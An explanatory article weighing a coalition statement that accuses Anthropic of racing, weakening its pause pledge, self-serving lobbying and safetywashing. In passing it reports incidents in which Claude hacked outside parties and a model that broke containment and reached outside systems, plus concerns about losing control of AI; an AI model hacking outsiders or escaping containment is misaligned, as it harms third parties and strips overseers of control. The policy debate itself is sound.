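Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn about self-improvement in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private. However, much of the evidence that its sales pitch contradicts its warnings is in a public filing, so Anthropic is hardly hiding the contradiction.

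### The promise to pause

The statement's second charge concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its models' abilities to the safeguards they need. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new version by someone who helped develop such policies in 2023, says the original idea was to make developers hurry to build safeguards. If a company has declared that it isn't safe to train a model with some dangerous ability without certain protections, it has a strong reason to get them ready in time.

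In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone if it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that keeping such a commitment blindly while competitors pressed ahead would not make the world safer. The critical post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change and was not at the company when it made the original commitments, now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

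The argument has some force. If Anthropic were two months ahead of a less careful rival and stopped for six months, the first dangerous system would arrive only two months later and the rival would build it, so the pause could make things worse.

But everyone in a race can reason this way, which is why races are dangerous, according to the 2023 overview. CAIS's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development becomes a reason to loosen them further. Trust is also at issue, because some people may have joined or supported Anthropic partly because of a promise that it later withdrew. The critical post raises the question of how much the company gained from them.

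So the signatories are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges. They are less convincing when they say it did so "quietly", since the press covered the change and its advocates defended it at length. A better complaint is that in September, answering criticism from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned, the company cited its scaling policy as evidence of its caution. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* described this policy as setting out when to slow development, and a reader could easily have missed that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop unilaterally.

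### Self-serving regulation

The lobbying charge is the hardest to judge. In September 2026 a draft federal bill leaked, which Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices. Zvi describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended it in a long statement that Zvi reprinted with objections. They disagreed about three main points:

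- Blocking a model: Under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary could act alone, but under Anthropic's draft the department would have to ask a federal court, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino said that such a large power needed protection against abuse. Zvi replied that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it later. He also worried that the company would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside.
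- The threshold for serious harm: The draft used California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Zvi objected that the Hugging Face attack would not have met them. But Cimino said the draft also required a report whenever a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems, which would seem to cover that attack.
- State laws: The draft would override many state rules on AI safety. Cimino said that states would keep their laws on whistleblowers, child protection and liability, and promised to make clearer that they could also set standards for evaluators and for a company's ability to shut down a model. Zvi thought the federal standard was far too weak to justify giving up the state laws.

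A high bar for blocking models and fewer state laws would both suit Anthropic. However, the draft would also have let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. SB 53 does not allow this, and no AI company has a commercial reason to want it. The role for courts doesn't prove bad faith either, because SB 1047, which the Action Fund co-sponsored, also relied on a court. Zvi may well be right that the draft was weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, but that doesn't necessarily make it selfish.

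CAIS also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. The California allegation is true of SB 1047, since Anthropic asked for less enforcement before giving the amended bill qualified support. Dario Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Mint reports the New York allegation without giving an example.

Other signatories have the opposite complaint, that Anthropic wants too much regulation. In July 2026 it was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign a letter, led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, against restricting open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei says he doesn't want to ban such models, but he does want mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means using one AI model to train another. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic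 Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* suggests that his real aim is to control the technology. Dellinger reports that Verdon similarly worries that Anthropic will use safety rules to shut out competitors.

The phrase "self-serving regulation" therefore covers both people who think Anthropic's rules are too weak and those who think they are too strict. CAIS belongs in the first group. In 2023 its researchers wanted developers to show that a model posed minimal risk before releasing it for anyone to download, a requirement at least as strict as what Amodei is asking for.

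### Amodei's answer to his critics

Anthropic didn't immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. But Amodei had already answered many of the same charges in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's former policy counsel. Zvi also reprinted that reply.

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". The company hopes to raise the standard for everyone by showing that AI can be built responsibly, and he says he has learned repeatedly that this works much better from the frontier. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators, which is some evidence for the strategy, but rivals can copy a weaker pledge just as easily.

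He also lists steps that lost the company money or political support. Anthropic blocks so many biology questions that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. It had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, after building stronger safeguards against hacking. It refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and it has supported export controls on chips even though it depends on partners who oppose them.

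Most of these steps address malicious use or competition with China, while CAIS's charges are mainly about the race between companies, organizational risks and rogue AI. Both sides could be largely right, because a company can work hard to keep terrorists from using its models and still build self-improving AI too fast. Anthropic and the Action Fund largely agree on export controls.

Amodei said more about racing in his answers to Calvin's own list, which included deals for $500 billion in computing power, a team designing chips and heavy spending on automating AI research. He replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call to pace the frontier. This doesn't really answer CAIS, which argued in 2023 that ordinary business can produce a dangerous race.

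He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three other matters better: the draft bill, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, which is the most relevant of the three to organizational risks because a company that explains away an accident is less likely to learn from it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a critic's forum post, adds complaints about weak governance and about severance agreements that stopped former staff from criticizing the company. According to the critic, Anthropic gave up those agreements only after people had attacked OpenAI for similar ones.

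Many of Anthropic's employees seem to want AI development to slow down. In July 2026, staff at several AI companies signed a public statement on the pace of frontier AI development. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Cimino said that Anthropic would explore policies to let the government adjust the pace of the whole industry, but that these ideas were too new for the draft bill.

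Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and a signatory, thinks this falls far short of what Anthropic's own beliefs require. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he isn't sure whether it's moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He complains that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. Amodei's list addresses this criticism least well, since a company that really thought it was trapped in a race would be expected to make escaping it a priority.

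### Utilitarianism as a motive

In a statement quoted by Constantin, Hendrycks said people who disagree on almost everything had united against a company that equates "its own dominance" with the greater good. Two months earlier, he had described one way people at AI companies might come to think like that.

Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine "a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might accept some risk of human extinction to bring it about. Utilitarianism is the view that we should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. If AI systems could one day be conscious, much happier than people and far more numerous, a utilitarian might prefer a universe full of them to one with humans in it.

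Utilitarianism by itself isn't a reason to hurry. If the future could last for millions of years, waiting 20 years for safer technology would lose very little of its value, while extinction could lose nearly all of it. A utilitarian would be tempted to race to build AI only if she thought the AI systems that replaced us would be happy anyway, or that somebody worse would build them first. According to Soares, AI company leaders publicly give a version of the second reason, and a person can believe it without being a utilitarian.

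Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the essay directly. Its leaders describe different motives in public. Favaro and Clark wrote about benefits to science and healthcare, and Amodei's reply to Calvin is about raising safety standards and protecting people from biological weapons. Public statements can't prove what someone privately wants, but the claim that a company's leaders would risk human extinction for the sake of happy machines should require strong evidence.

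The essay is also somewhat at odds with the 2023 overview, in which competition pushes even well-meaning companies to take risks. If that is correct, Anthropic would probably behave much as it does now whatever its leaders thought about ethics, and replacing them would change little. Utilitarian ideas are common in effective altruism, the movement CAIS's main donors belong to.

### Why only Anthropic

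The statement's preamble concedes that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. It singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues called safetywashing in 2023. A company can also do more to shape the law if legislators trust it.

One signatory, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, said his concerns were not limited to Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open-weight models, agreed that the company was seeking power but found the statement "too strong" and didn't sign. Zvi thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. If so, "not a safe AI company" is true but doesn't help a customer or an engineer choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's business could go to a less careful rival.

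A lawsuit filed six days earlier avoids this problem. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together over the danger of losing control of AI. A court order against all five would slow the race without favouring any of them.

It is also unclear who would gain from the statement. Hendrycks used to advise xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and Dellinger notes that the statement's title repeats one of Elon Musk's insults. But SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents a data centre to Anthropic, so Musk's companies would lose money if Anthropic had to shrink.

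Hendrycks gave CAIS's explanation for why other safety groups have said so little when he wrote on X that many of them privately agreed with the statement but were afraid to lose relationships or future funding. Nobody outside those conversations can check this, but the groups do have a financial incentive to stay quiet, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares and the flotation valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. But CAIS overstates the point when it calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety, since most of the grants to CAIS itself in 2023 and 2024 came from Good Ventures.

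Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* argues that the charge of seeking power also applies to CAIS and other signatories, because they too want a central authority to decide what people may do with AI. This fairly describes some of their proposals, such as MIRI's plan to gather AI chips in monitored facilities. It isn't true of the whole coalition, which includes people who oppose most AI regulation, and the statement proposes no law.

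The statement's only request is that people "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, and it doesn't explain how. Tegmark urged investors to think twice before buying shares, but the statement was published only a day before Anthropic's flotation and could hardly have affected it. The flotation raised more than $81 billion, the most ever. Legislators could give less weight to Anthropic's advice, and engineers could refuse to work there, but anyone who wants a rule that also binds Anthropic's competitors will have to look to the lawsuit, the FRONTIER Act or Amodei's own proposals for pacing.
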